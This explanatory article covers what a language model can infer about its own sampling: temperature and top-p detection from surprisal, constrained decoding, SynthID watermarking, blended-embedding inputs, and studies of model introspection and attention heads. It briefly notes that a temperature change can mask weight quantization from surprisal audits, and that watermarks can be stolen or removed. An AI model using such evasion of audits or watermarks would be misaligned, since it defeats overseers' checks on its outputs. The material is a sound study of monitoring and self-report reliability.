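The sampler's settings usually stay the same for a whole reply, so they affect many tokens. One "pear" is weak evidence about the temperature, since it is only 1.8 times as likely at a temperature of 2 as at 1. But if a reply contained 100 positions like this one, the average surprisal under the network's own probabilities would be about 1.00 nats at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 2 it would be about 1.55, because the sampler would pick "fig" and "quince" more often. Averages over 100 draws at a temperature of 1 typically differ from 1.00 by about 0.09, so 1.55 would stand out clearly.

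The temperature affects later activations only by affecting which tokens appear, so two replies with identical tokens still give the network identical inputs, as the equations imply. The evidence about the temperature is in the tokens, which are available to both the model and an outside observer, but it is useful only when combined with the probabilities.

Real replies contain far less of this evidence. Asvin G. and Lindsey found almost no entropy at half the positions in a chatbot's own replies. Doubling the temperature there usually changes nothing, and smaller changes are even harder to detect. Karvonen and colleagues compared temperatures of 1.1 and 1.0, using about a million tokens for each configuration. For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, the check based on a shared seed needed up to a few thousand tokens to detect the difference. For the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, run on a mixture of graphics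 processors, the average surprisal could reliably detect the difference, but the seed-based average could not.

An observer who relies on average surprisal has to allow for the subject of the text, because lists of consecutive numbers have much lower surprisal than lists of random numbers, even when the sampler works correctly. Karvonen and colleagues also showed that a change in temperature can hide another change. They ran a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with its weights coarsely rounded to save memory, and adjusted the temperature until its average surprisal matched the original's. Checks based on average surprisal then did little better than chance, so a normal average is weak evidence that the temperature was normal.

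### Constraints the network never receives

Developers often restrict the sampler to tokens that fit a particular format, a technique called constrained decoding. If a program needs a list of product codes, for example, the software can set the probability of every token that would break the format to zero and rescale the rest. Unless the prompt also describes the format, the network computes its probabilities as if every token were available.

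Suppose a grocer's ordering system accepts only fruits in stock, which today are pears and figs. The sampler gives "pear" a probability of 0.731 and "fig" 0.269, though the network itself gives "pear" only 0.086. If only pears were in stock, the sampler would have to pick "pear", but the token's surprisal under the network's probabilities would still be 2.45 nats. Anyone who recomputed those probabilities without knowing about the stock list would mistake "pear" for an unlikely random draw.

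The context also doesn't show whether tokens were banned or the sampler malfunctioned. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug in Anthropic's service that systematically kept the most likely tokens from being picked and went unnoticed for weeks. It put Thai or Chinese characters in replies to English prompts and caused obvious syntax errors in code. A network continuing one of those replies would have received the stray characters as part of its own answer, with nothing in the context to show that the sampler had caused them.

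The researchers also simulated a subtler fault, in which the sampler ignores the logits one time in 100 and picks at random from the top 2 or the top 32 tokens. They detected both versions fairly quickly for Llama 3.1 8B. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the seed-based average missed the top-2 version when they pooled results from different hardware, though other ways of combining the scores worked better. When the fault picks the second most likely token, the result usually looks like ordinary sampling.

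### Randomness that depends on a key

With watermarking, a draw can leave a pattern that one party can read but the model cannot. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, a system Google built to mark the output of its Gemini chatbots. It changes only the sampler. Before each token, the software feeds the four most recent tokens and a secret key into a hash function, which returns a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. For "My favourite fruit is the", the four tokens would be "favourite", "fruit", "is" and "the", if each is a single token.

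That number determines a score of 0 or 1 for every token in the vocabulary. The sampler then draws two candidates from the model's usual probabilities and keeps the one with the higher score, breaking ties at random. The full system repeats this as a knockout tournament, with new scores in each round. The experiments generally used 30 rounds, which would require more than a billion candidates if the software drew them one by one, so the paper also gives a vectorised version.

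Suppose that in one round the key gives "pear" and "fig" a score of 1 and the other fruits 0. The combined probability of "pear" and "fig" is $q = 0.118$. The round multiplies the probability of each token that scores 1 by $2 - q$ and of each token that scores 0 by $1 - q$, so "pear" rises from 0.086 to 0.162 and "apple" falls from 0.636 to 0.561. Another key would favour other fruits. Averaged over all keys, each fruit keeps its original probability, so nobody without the key can detect the watermark from a single token.

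Someone with the key can hash the same four tokens, look up the scores and see that "pear" scored 1, without the network or its probabilities. One token is weak evidence, because half of all tokens score 1 by chance. In watermarked text, the average score for one round rises to about 0.63 at positions like the five-fruit one. It is about 0.55 for the chatbot that gave "apple" a probability of 0.90, and stays at 0.5 where the network gives one token a probability of 1. As with temperature, evidence accumulates slowly in text where one token usually has most of the probability.

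Even the holder of the key cannot reconstruct the draw. The key fixes the scores, but the candidates come from ordinary random numbers, and nothing records those. The system also skips the watermark whenever the same four tokens have already occurred in the reply, to avoid repeatedly favouring the same next token. A high average score shows that a reply probably came from a watermarked sampler, but not why any particular word was chosen.

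The network receives the tokens but not the key, so it cannot compute the scores. The hash function is designed to produce output that is practically indistinguishable from random numbers without the key. Dathathri and colleagues list attacks in which people steal, imitate or remove watermarks, so the pattern is not perfectly secure against someone who studies enough output. Ordinary users do not seem to notice it. In a live test on nearly 20 million Gemini responses, the rates of positive and negative feedback differed by at most 0.02 percentage points between responses with and without the watermark, and neither difference was statistically significant.

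### Feeding the probabilities back

A system could keep a record by writing each token's probability into the context as text, though this would make the context several times longer. Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Text Generation Beyond Discrete Token Sampling*, put the information into the embedding instead. Their method, Mixture of Inputs, leaves the sampler and the visible text alone. Once the sampler has picked a token, the network receives a weighted average of the embeddings of all the tokens it considered, with most of the weight on the one that was picked. The weight of token $i$ is

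$$w_i = \frac{\hat H p_i + (\beta + 1 - \hat H)\, \delta_i}{\beta + 1} ,$$

where $\delta_i$ is 1 for the sampled token and 0 for every other. $\hat H$ is the entropy divided by its largest possible value, so it runs from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a setting that shifts weight towards the sampled token. If the network is certain, $\hat H$ is zero and the input is the ordinary embedding.

If the five fruits are the entire vocabulary, $\hat H$ is 0.62. With $\beta$ at 1, the input after "pear" is 71.6 per cent "pear", 19.8 per cent "apple", 7.3 per cent "mango" and traces of the other two, which would be a fairly clear record that "apple" was the most likely token. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has a much larger maximum entropy, so the same probabilities give an $\hat H$ of 0.087, and the input is 96 per cent "pear" and less than 3 per cent "apple".

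Zhuang and colleagues tested Mixture of Inputs on four open-weight models, with no extra training, using competition mathematics, arithmetic puzzles, graduate-level science questions and programming. It raised the average score from 56.1 to 57.9 per cent. Scores rose in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task and fell by 0.23 points in the other.

Some of that gain may come from tuning. For the mathematics and the puzzles, the researchers reported each method's results at its best settings, chosen from 72 combinations for Mixture of Inputs and 12 for ordinary sampling. The gain there averaged 2.3 points. On the other two tasks, where they fixed the settings in advance, it averaged 1.3 points, which is probably a fairer estimate.

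Weighting tokens by their probabilities alone, with no extra weight on the sampled one, usually made the models worse. The average fell to 49.3 per cent, and Nemotron-Super-49B's programming score fell from 39.9 to 16.0. This is probably because the network no longer receives a clear indication of which word is in the text. If "pear" were sampled, the network could get an input that was mostly "apple" and have to continue a sentence about pears.

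*Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens* (2025) goes further by replacing the sampled token's embedding with a mixture of $k$ tokens during reasoning. These can be the $k$ most likely tokens or different ones drawn at random. When the marker that closes the reasoning becomes the most likely next token, the model returns to generating one token at a time.

Zhuang and colleagues measured only accuracy, so their results do not show whether a model with blended inputs could tell a user that "pear" had been an unlikely choice. The blend also would not reveal the random number drawn, because its weights depend only on the probabilities and the chosen token. Random numbers of 0.93 and 0.97 would give the network the same vector.

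## What a token's improbability says about how it was chosen

A network that received blended embeddings would have a rough record of its own probabilities. Even an exact record, covering every word the model might have written, would show only that a word in its reply, such as "pear", had been unlikely. Any conclusion about how the word got there would also require knowing how often unlikely words come up by chance, what else might have put the word there, and which settings the sampler used.

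### Excess surprisal

With the five fruits at a temperature of 1, the surprisal of "pear" is 2.45 nats and the entropy is 1.00, so "pear" is 1.45 nats more surprising than the average draw. The difference is the token's excess surprisal:

$$e(x) = s(x) - H .$$

"Apple" has an excess of −0.55, "mango" 0.45, "fig" 2.45 and "quince" 3.45. The five tokens' values average zero when weighted by their probabilities, because entropy is the average surprisal. A sampler that draws from the full distribution at a temperature of 1 therefore produces text whose excess surprisal averages about zero, whatever the subject.

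Subtracting the entropy matters because at some positions every token is improbable. If a user asks for a random number from 1 to 1,000 and the network gives each number the same probability, any answer has a surprisal of 6.91 nats but an excess of zero. The chatbot's "pear", with a probability of 0.02, has a lower surprisal of 3.91 nats but a higher excess of 3.48, because the network gave "apple" most of the probability.

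A positive excess is still an ordinary event. Among the five fruits, "pear" comes up about once in twelve draws, and one draw in eight gives "pear" or a less likely fruit. Over 100 such positions, the chance that "pear" never appears is about one in 8,000. In the chatbot example, where "pear" is rarer, it would still appear about 20 times in 1,000 replies to the same question.

Ordinary greedy decoding never picks a token with a positive excess, because it always picks the most likely token, which has the lowest surprisal, and the lowest surprisal cannot exceed the average. Given the excess of "pear", a model could rule out ordinary greedy decoding, but not the unusual case in which a developer has banned "apple" and "mango".

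### Was the word inserted?

An outsider might also have typed the word. Suppose one does so at one position in 100, picking each of the five fruits with equal probability. At all other positions, the sampler runs at temperature 1 with a top-p of 0.9.

Over 1,000 such positions, the outsider fills ten and puts "pear" in two of them. The sampler fills the other 990 and picks "pear" with probability 0.090, which makes about 89. Given these numbers, the probability that the outsider inserted a particular "pear" is 2 in 91, or 2.2 per cent. That is roughly double the 1 per cent probability before the token was known, but still small.

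"Fig" is less likely under the network's probabilities, so it should raise more suspicion. With no top-p, the sampler produces about 31 figs over the 990 positions and the outsider inserts two, so the probability that a given "fig" was inserted is 6 per cent. A top-p of 0.9 removes "fig" from the sampler's options, so any "fig" that appears must be the outsider's.

The table gives the probability of insertion for each fruit under four settings, always starting from 1 per cent.

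| Fruit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 1, top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| apple | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| mango | 1.7% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| pear | 11% | 2.3% | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| fig | 49% | 6.0% | 2.1% | 100% |
| quince | 87% | 15% | 3.4% | 100% |

The network's probabilities are the same in every column and only the sampler's settings differ, yet the probability that someone inserted "fig" ranges from 2 to 100 per cent. Even a perfect record of the network's probabilities would not be enough to determine which column applies.

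The model could average over the columns it considers possible. If it assigned equal probability to plain sampling at a temperature of 1 and the same sampling with a top-p of 0.9, a "fig" would put the probability of insertion at 11 per cent and cut the probability that top-p was on from 50 to 6 per cent. One token is evidence about both questions but cannot settle either. The entries of 100 per cent also assume that nothing else interferes with the sampler. If a grocer's stock list restricted the output to pears and figs, the sampler would often produce "fig" without anyone inserting it.

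Bayes' rule shows which quantities matter. Let $\pi$ be the prior probability of insertion, $q(x)$ the chance that the outsider would pick word $x$, and $p'(x)$ the chance that the sampler would, after its settings have reshaped the probabilities. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{inserted} \mid x)}{P(\text{sampled} \mid x)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \cdot \frac{q(x)}{p'(x)} .$$

Entropy doesn't affect how much a word's surprisal changes the odds that it was inserted, so excess surprisal is the wrong measure here. A word's surprisal raises those odds only if it exceeds the surprisal the word would have had if the outsider had chosen it. For a random pick among five fruits, the surprisal to exceed is ln 5, or 1.61 nats. At a temperature of 1, the surprisal of "pear" is 0.84 nats higher than this, which multiplies the odds of insertion by 2.3.

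The answer is therefore only as reliable as the assumption about how the outsider picks tokens. If the outsider always types "pear", seeing "pear" raises the probability of insertion to about 10 per cent. If the outsider picks any of 100,000 tokens at random, a sensible fruit is strong evidence that the sampler chose it, and the probability of insertion falls to about one in a million. If the outsider runs a copy of the same model with the same settings, the probability stays at exactly 1 per cent, whichever fruit appears.

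### Estimating the settings from many tokens

A reply's average surprisal reflects the sampler's temperature. Under the network's own probabilities, the average surprisal of the five fruits is 0.61 nats at a temperature of 0.5, 1.00 at 1 and 1.55 at 2.

At a temperature of 1, the surprisal of a single draw has a standard deviation of 0.87 nats. Averaging ten draws reduces that to 0.27, so the averages expected at temperatures 1 and 2 are two standard errors apart. Individual draws vary more at a temperature of 2, with a standard deviation of 1.22 nats, so it takes about 20 draws to separate the averages by two of the larger standard errors. A test that mistakes either temperature for the other at most 5% of the time would need about 40 draws.

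Mikhaylovskiy (2026), in *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models*, turns the idea into a general method. It uses the maximum-likelihood estimate, the temperature that makes the observed text most probable. This is the temperature $\hat T$ at which the logits of the tokens that appeared add up to the total the softmax would predict:

$$\sum_t z_t(x_t) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[z_t \mid \hat T\right] .$$

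Suppose ten positions gave five apples, two mangoes, two pears and a fig. Their logits add up to 21, an average of 2.10. The softmax predicts an average of 2.45 at a temperature of 1, 2.13 at 1.5 and 1.91 at 2, so the best estimate of the temperature is about 1.56. The estimate is loose because these ten fruits are only 1.7 times as likely at a temperature of 2 as at 1. With 200 such positions sampled at a temperature of 1, the estimate would typically be off by about 0.08.

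Mikhaylovskiy tested the method on open-weight models with up to 14 billion weights. Each model wrote ten texts of 200 tokens at every temperature from about 0 to 2.4 in steps of 0.1, without top-k or top-p, and estimated the temperature of its own texts. For most models, the estimates were close to the true settings in the middle of the range. They failed at low temperatures because several settings produced the same text. They also drifted at high temperatures, which the paper does not explain.

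Estimating a text's sampling temperature requires logits, but they need not come from the model that wrote the text. Models from the Qwen, Llama and Granite families estimated one another's temperatures reasonably well, and did best within a family. Other pairs did badly. Some versions of DeepSeek's reasoning models consistently overestimated the temperature of other models' text, and Mikhaylovskiy suggests this was probably because fine-tuning had narrowed their distributions. Tokens that were likely under the model that wrote the text would then be improbable under the estimating model, which would raise the estimate.

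The method also gives a temperature for text that no sampler produced. Measured with Qwen3 14B Base, human-written jokes averaged 1.10 and Python code 0.92, with most collections close to 1. A well-trained base model should give a value near 1 for human writing, so a long passage typed by a person could be mistaken for one sampled at temperature 1.

Different temperature and top-p settings can produce the same mean surprisal. For the five fruits, sampling at a temperature of 1 with a top-p of 0.9 gives a mean of 0.88 nats, as does sampling from the full distribution at a temperature of about 0.84. But the second setting produces "fig" or "quince" about once in 39 draws, while the top-p cutoff excludes both.

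In *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System*, Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues (2023) used the absence of certain words to infer how a system chose its tokens. They sent the system the same prompt many times and counted the different words that came back. When they asked ChatGPT to roll a twenty-sided die, it returned only 14 of the 20 numbers. To tell top-k from top-p, they compared two prompts with very different numbers of plausible answers, since only top-p would keep more tokens for the prompt with more plausible answers.

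For four open models with a top-k between 1 and 500, the researchers' estimates missed by between 0.9 and 2.3 on average. For ChatGPT, four prompts gave top-p estimates between 0.74 and 0.86, averaging 0.81, but the researchers could not check these estimates. *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* (2023) also covers temperature, including when it is combined with top-k and top-p.

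Raising the temperature has the opposite effect, making normally rare words more likely. *Before and After Temperature* (2026), a study of creative writing, reports that a temperature of 1.5 moves about 13 percentage points of probability to tokens outside the set that originally held the top 90 per cent of it. In the five-fruit example, only 6 points move out of the equivalent set. A real vocabulary has many more low-probability tokens, so high temperatures should be easier to detect in real text wherever the network is uncertain.

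A model cannot use Ippolito and colleagues' method mid-reply, because it gets only one draw from each context. It could in principle use Mikhaylovskiy's, since the network computed all the logits, but it would have to recover them from earlier positions, compare them with the tokens that appeared and keep a running total. That total would build up slowly in an assistant's own low-entropy replies.

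### Asking a model for its temperature

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, prompted Google's Gemini models to estimate their own sampling temperature. When the prompt contained only that request, Gemini Pro 1.0 usually generated a denial that it had a temperature. When they added that it was a language model with such a setting, it generated a correct guess at a low temperature and rambling text with no answer at a high one.

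They then asked it to write a short sentence about elephants, reflect on whether its temperature was high or low "given the sentence you wrote", and end with one word, HIGH or LOW. At temperature 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, called the sentence simple and factual, and answered LOW. At 1.5, it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding across flood plains for love, noted the odd imagery, and answered HIGH.

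Comșa and Shanahan call this a minimal case of introspection. Under their "lightweight" definition, a model's self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state to the report. Here the temperature affected the sentence, and the model reasoned from the sentence to its answer. They also give an example that does not meet the definition, in which Gemini Pro 1.5 wrote a poem and then, describing its creative process, claimed to have read the poem aloud several times. It could not have done this, and the description most plausibly came from the many human accounts of writing in its training data.

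The paper offers these examples as an analysis of a concept and leaves measuring accuracy to others. The answers were not always accurate, and they varied a great deal at high temperatures.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) took up the measurement that summer in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. The Gemini models from the first paper were no longer available, so they used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They asked each model for a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" sentence or simply a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*). They ran each of the nine prompts three times at every temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, for 567 replies per model.

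The wording of the prompt largely determined the answer. All four models nearly always reported HIGH after a "crazy" sentence and LOW after a "factual" one, regardless of the real temperature. The sentence's subject had less effect, but three of the four reported HIGH more often for a fictional creature than for an elephant.

In a second experiment, they compared each model's judgement of its own temperature with an observer's judgement based on the same sentences. They kept only the sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 or below and 1.5 or above. The observer was either the same model in a fresh conversation or one of the other three models, and it received the sentence and a description of the prompt. Neither the self-reports nor the observers' guesses were more accurate than chance, and models did no better on their own temperature than on another model's.

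The result is good evidence that these models based their answers on the style of the sentence, but weaker evidence about what they could have inferred. The prompts account for part of the chance-level accuracy. A model that always answers LOW for "factual" and HIGH for "crazy" will be right half the time on those prompts, which make up two thirds of the total. Even if it answered correctly for every neutral sentence, its overall accuracy would be only 67 per cent.

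The comparison with observers has a smaller flaw. Each model judged itself in the same reply as the sentence, at the same temperature, while the observers ran at a temperature of 0. If a model gives HIGH a probability of 0.9 and LOW 0.1, the sampler always picks HIGH at a temperature of 0 but only 75 per cent of the time at 2. Sampling may therefore have turned some accurate self-reports into wrong ones.

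A single short sentence may also contain too little evidence for any observer to infer the sampling temperature. Neither paper computes how well an ideal observer, given the exact probability of every token, could have told a temperature of 0.5 from 1.5 in these sentences. If the ideal observer would have done well, the models failed to use information they had computed. If it would have done little better than chance, the test was too hard, and the lack of a self-advantage is weak evidence. A retest with replies of several hundred tokens, scored against the maximum-likelihood estimate, could distinguish the two explanations.

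Such a test is becoming harder to run on the newest commercial models because several companies no longer let users change the temperature. A fixed temperature also weakens one of Comșa and Shanahan's arguments, that a model could not have learned its temperature in training because the user sets it for each conversation. A company that always uses the same temperature could train the model to state it.

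### Two definitions of introspection

Song and colleagues object to the lightweight definition with an analogy. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. If the person reads it and correctly says they have a fever, a causal process links their body to an accurate report. But few people would call this introspection, because anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer.

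They propose that introspection must yield information about a system's internal states more reliably than any process that is available to a third party and uses no more computation. They call this privileged self-access. The process doesn't have to be perfectly reliable. They require privileged self-access because people would like to rely on a model's reports about itself instead of using an outside evaluator, and a report that an evaluator could have written just as well doesn't remove the need for one.

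There is also an argument for the lightweight definition. Comșa and Shanahan point out that, on one family of theories, people know their own minds much as they know other people's, by interpreting behaviour. If these theories are right, a strict requirement of privileged access might exclude much of what people call introspection. They also note that newer models can do the whole process in hidden reasoning, which the user never reads. Song and colleagues answer that this makes no practical difference, because an outsider could still prompt the model for a text and judge the temperature from that.

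The two definitions classify some explanations of "pear" the same way and others differently. Suppose a user asks whether "pear" was a fluke, and the model correctly answers that it was.

- If the model reasoned that most people would say "apple", any reader could have done the same, so the answer fails the test of privileged access. It meets the lightweight definition only if the model's own probabilities influenced the answer.
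- If the model used what the cache holds from the position before "pear", the answer meets both definitions. An outsider would have to run the model over the text again to get the same information.
- If the model claimed to know the random number, its claim would fail both, because that number never reaches the network.

The definition's clause about computation largely decides the second case. Oddly, it makes whether a model introspects depend partly on what outsiders can do with little computation. If someone found a quick way to read a model's probabilities from its text alone, the model would no longer count as introspecting, even though its weights hadn't changed. Song and colleagues mention a related difficulty. A shortcut that let a model report the value of one neuron would satisfy their definition, though it hardly seems like introspection, and they suggest excluding such low-level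 states.

Temperature is an awkward test case for either side because it is a sampler setting that affects the network only through the sampled tokens. The internality criterion in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* excludes reports that a model bases on reading its own output, so no self-report of temperature can fully meet it. At best, a model could combine the public tokens with its own record of their probabilities, and only that record would be privileged.

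Later papers have mostly sided with Song and colleagues on the need for privileged access. In *In-Context Neurofeedback*, Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) define a strict version. An observer who knows only the input and output texts must be unable to recover the quantity reliably, and the model must be able to access it because its internal states encode it. They count the sampling process among those internal states, although the sampler runs outside the network. They write that an outside model could infer the temperature in the temperature study. But Song and colleagues found that outsiders, like the models themselves, did no better than chance, so the study does not show that outsiders can infer the temperature.

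Aoki and colleagues' own experiment keeps the visible text constant. A model had to output the same sentence 50 times. After each turn it received a score computed from its activations, which it was told to maximise. In a control condition the scores were random. For the sentences whose full course the paper shows, the activations drifted in the same direction whether the scores rewarded that direction, rewarded the opposite one or were random. Across four models and three datasets, some differences between conditions were statistically significant, but they were small and inconsistent.

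Lederman and Mahowald, who both co-wrote the reply to Comșa and Shanahan, have since reported a limited kind of introspection. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), they added a vector for a concept to the activations of Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. At the best layer, 54 per cent of Qwen's coherent replies and 32 per cent of Llama's were yes. There were no yes replies in the control runs (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama).

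The models were much worse at naming the concept, succeeding at most 14 per cent of the time. Three quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". The paper concludes that the models detect that something is unusual and then make up the content, but that the result depends heavily on the layer and the wording. At many layers, Qwen was just as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself.

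In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) doubt that even this counts as introspection. They require both privileged access and a report that comes from a second-order computation, one that represents the model's own states as such. A rule that prints a warning whenever the activations grow too large would detect injections reliably without representing the model's states in this way.

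Singh and colleagues tested whether models that report injected concepts are detecting the injection itself or just something unusual. They added trials in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept, but nothing was injected into its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had detected injections at better than chance, often reported an injection in these trials too. Even when the models could answer that the prompt had manipulated them, they could not reliably tell the two cases apart. By this standard, a model that noticed "pear" was improbable would have shown only that it can detect something unusual, and a "pear" typed by a person is unusual in the same way.

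There is some positive evidence too, though the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts two findings and calls the overall evidence mixed. Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour, and it did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical, and each model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

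Accuracy can also mislead in the other direction. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models to report internal values such as a single neuron's activation. After ordinary training, the reports were accurate on new text. But when the researchers replaced the neuron's value during the run, most reports stopped tracking it, particularly for neurons in late layers. The models had learned to predict the value from other cues that usually accompany it, which the researchers call causal bypass. Training on the replacement values largely fixed the problem.

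A "crazy" sentence is the same kind of cue, since it usually accompanies a high temperature but can occur without one. Tang and colleagues' check would not work for temperature, because it keeps the text the same, and changing the temperature but not the tokens changes nothing inside the network. The check could work for the probability of "pear", because the network computes that probability itself.

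## How a model can register surprise at the token it has just received

At the position of "the", the network computes a probability of 0.086 for "pear". The sampler then picks "pear", which enters the context as its own embedding, the same vector however probable the word was. Later computation can reflect that the word was improbable only if the network combines the word with the earlier prediction. Only attention can do this, because no other part of the network moves information between positions.

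### The comparison, layer by layer

Every position has a state, a vector that starts as the token's embedding and changes in each layer. A layer updates it in two steps. Attention adds information from that position and earlier ones, and then a small network called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes the result at that position alone. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a paper on how models encode the direction of cause and effect, sets this out in standard notation. Let $h_t^{(\ell)}$ be the state of position $t$ after layer $\ell$. Each of a layer's parallel query-key comparisons is called an attention head. With only one head, and without the rescaling steps, a layer computes

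$$u_t = h_t^{(\ell-1)} + \sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{ts}\, V h_s^{(\ell-1)}, \qquad h_t^{(\ell)} = u_t + \text{MLP}(u_t) ,$$

where $\alpha_{ts}$ is the attention weight that position $t$ gives to position $s$, and $V$ is the learned matrix that turns a state into a value. All the states on the right-hand side come from layer $\ell - 1$. In layer 3, for example, "pear" reads "the" as it stood after layer 2.

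Suppose a network has four layers, and an observer could decode from each state of "the" how surprising "pear" would be as the next word. In the table, the last surprisal comes from the five-fruit example, and the others are invented.

| State of "the" | Surprisal of "pear" decoded from it | Layer in which "pear" can read it | Later layers that can use the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| embedding | 8.0 | 1 | 3 |
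| after layer 1 | 7.0 | 2 | 2 |
| after layer 2 | 6.0 | 3 | 1 |
| after layer 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 0 |
| after layer 4 | 2.45 | none | none |

The network converts the state after layer 4 into logits. No other position reads that state, and the software doesn't cache it, because there is no fifth layer whose attention could use it. The best prediction available at the position of "pear" gives that token a probability of 0.03, or a surprisal of 3.5 nats, whereas the network's final prediction gave it a probability of 0.086.

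A comparison in layer 4 also comes too late for most purposes. Only that layer's MLP can still process the result before the network predicts the next token. The result ends up in the final state of "pear", which no later position can read either. If a user later asks about the word, the positions in the question can read a surprise signal at "pear" only if an earlier layer wrote it. Otherwise they have to attend to "the" and "pear" separately and compute the comparison.

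### How early a prediction forms

How much this matters depends on how early the network settles on a prediction. Researchers study this with the logit lens, which applies the network's last step, which produces logits, to the state after an earlier layer. The tuned lens adds a correction for each layer, trained to make the decoded probabilities match the model's final probabilities as closely as possible. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) preferred the tuned lens because early states may encode information in different directions from the final state, which makes the logit lens unreliable.

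*Darkness Visible* (2026) gives three examples from a network with 12 layers. "Lincoln" ranks first as the continuation of "Abraham" after layer 1, so the next position can read that prediction in almost every layer. In another text, "moon" overtakes "planet" only in the MLP of layer 11, so the next position can read that only in layer 12, with one MLP left to use it. In a text about the speed of light, the token "second" ranks first only in layer 12, the last layer, so no later position can read that prediction.

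In small models, a word's surprisal often keeps changing until late in the network. Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, tracked each word's surprisal through ten GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models with 12 to 48 layers. For 60 to 89 per cent of words, depending on the model, surprisal did not complete 90 per cent of its total change until the last fifth of the network.

They also computed an average depth for the change, weighting each layer by how much it moved the surprisal. The median was between 0.38 and 0.50, where 0 is the input and 1 the output. In the four-layer example the average is 0.54, although the 90 per cent mark does not come until layer 4. About half of the change can therefore happen by the middle layers, with a meaningful amount still to come near the end. The researchers wanted to predict how long people take to read each word, and they found that surprisal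 can change quite differently across the layers even for words with the same final surprisal. Two equally improbable tokens may therefore leave different amounts of evidence available at the next position.

Gupta and colleagues examined the early guesses of four models with up to 8 billion parameters. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top guess was one of the ten most frequent tokens more than 75 per cent of the time, compared with about a third for the final predictions. Almost 80 per cent of those early guesses changed by the last layer. If an attention head compared "pear" with an early guess like "of", the two would not match, and the same would be true of nearly any noun.

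By the middle of the network the guesses are better, and probably good enough to tell a fruit from a non-fruit. Gupta and colleagues found that when a model answers a multiple-choice question, the valid option letters reach the top ranks within the first half of the layers, but their order keeps changing until late. They confirmed this by replacing the state at the answer position with one from a task whose answer was "positive" or "negative". The model still answered with an option letter when they replaced the state in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they replaced it in a late one.

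If fruit names behave like option letters, a state from halfway through the network would show that "pear" was a reasonable candidate, but perhaps not that "apple" was well ahead of it. Predictions of nouns also settle in later layers, on average, than predictions of function words and punctuation. When an answer has several tokens, such as "New York City", the model needs the most layers to predict the first, so an odd first word is probably harder to detect this way than an odd continuation.

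These models are small or old. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Hu, 2026) covers more recent ones with 7 to 21 billion parameters, including gpt-oss-20B and a version of Llama-3.1-8B, and reports that tokens settle late in most of them. It uses the plain logit lens, which may make some predictions appear to form later than they do. A lens also decodes only information that the model's last step could turn into logits, so attention may be able to use hints of a prediction that the lens misses.

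The stored prediction does not reflect the sampler's settings, so any surprise the network computes for "pear" corresponds to a probability of 0.086, or an approximation of it, even at a temperature of 2. A high temperature would make such signals more frequent but no weaker. If a person typed "fig" where top-p had excluded it, the network would still treat it as a word with a probability of 0.032.

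### Concordance heads

Attention can make the comparison because its weights depend on how well two vectors match. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found heads in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that seem to check whether two pieces of information agree.

Their method describes each state as a sum of features, directions that become active for something recognisable, such as bananas or the colour yellow. A head computes its attention score as the dot product of a query and a key, both of which are linear functions of the states. The score therefore splits into one term for every pair of features:

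$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\, (f_i \cdot W f_j) .$$

Here $f_i$ is the vector for feature $i$, $a_i$ is how active it is at the position the head attends from, $b_j$ is how active feature $j$ is at the position it might attend to, and $W$ is the head's fixed matrix. Sorting the terms by size shows which pairs of features made the head attend where it did. But the softmax then compares the scores across all positions, and the list does not directly explain why the head passed over the others.

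The researchers asked the model whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and it answered "Yes". When they changed "yellow" to "red", it answered "No". One group of heads at the colour word attended strongly to "banana" when the colour fitted, and another group did so when it did not. The researchers called these concordance heads and discordance heads. They had expected the network to work out "yellow" from "banana" and "color", then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of that.

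When a concordance head attends to "banana", it adds a feature for plausible properties to the colour word's state. A discordance head adds a feature for statements that do not fit. Later layers use these features to produce the answer.

To test this account, Kamath and colleagues reduced a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the queries, without changing the text. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling up the output of a single head was enough to change the answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" through concordance heads took a stronger intervention than changing "Yes" to "No" through discordance heads. They suggest that several heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, so that all must agree for a "Yes" but one clear mismatch is enough for a "No".

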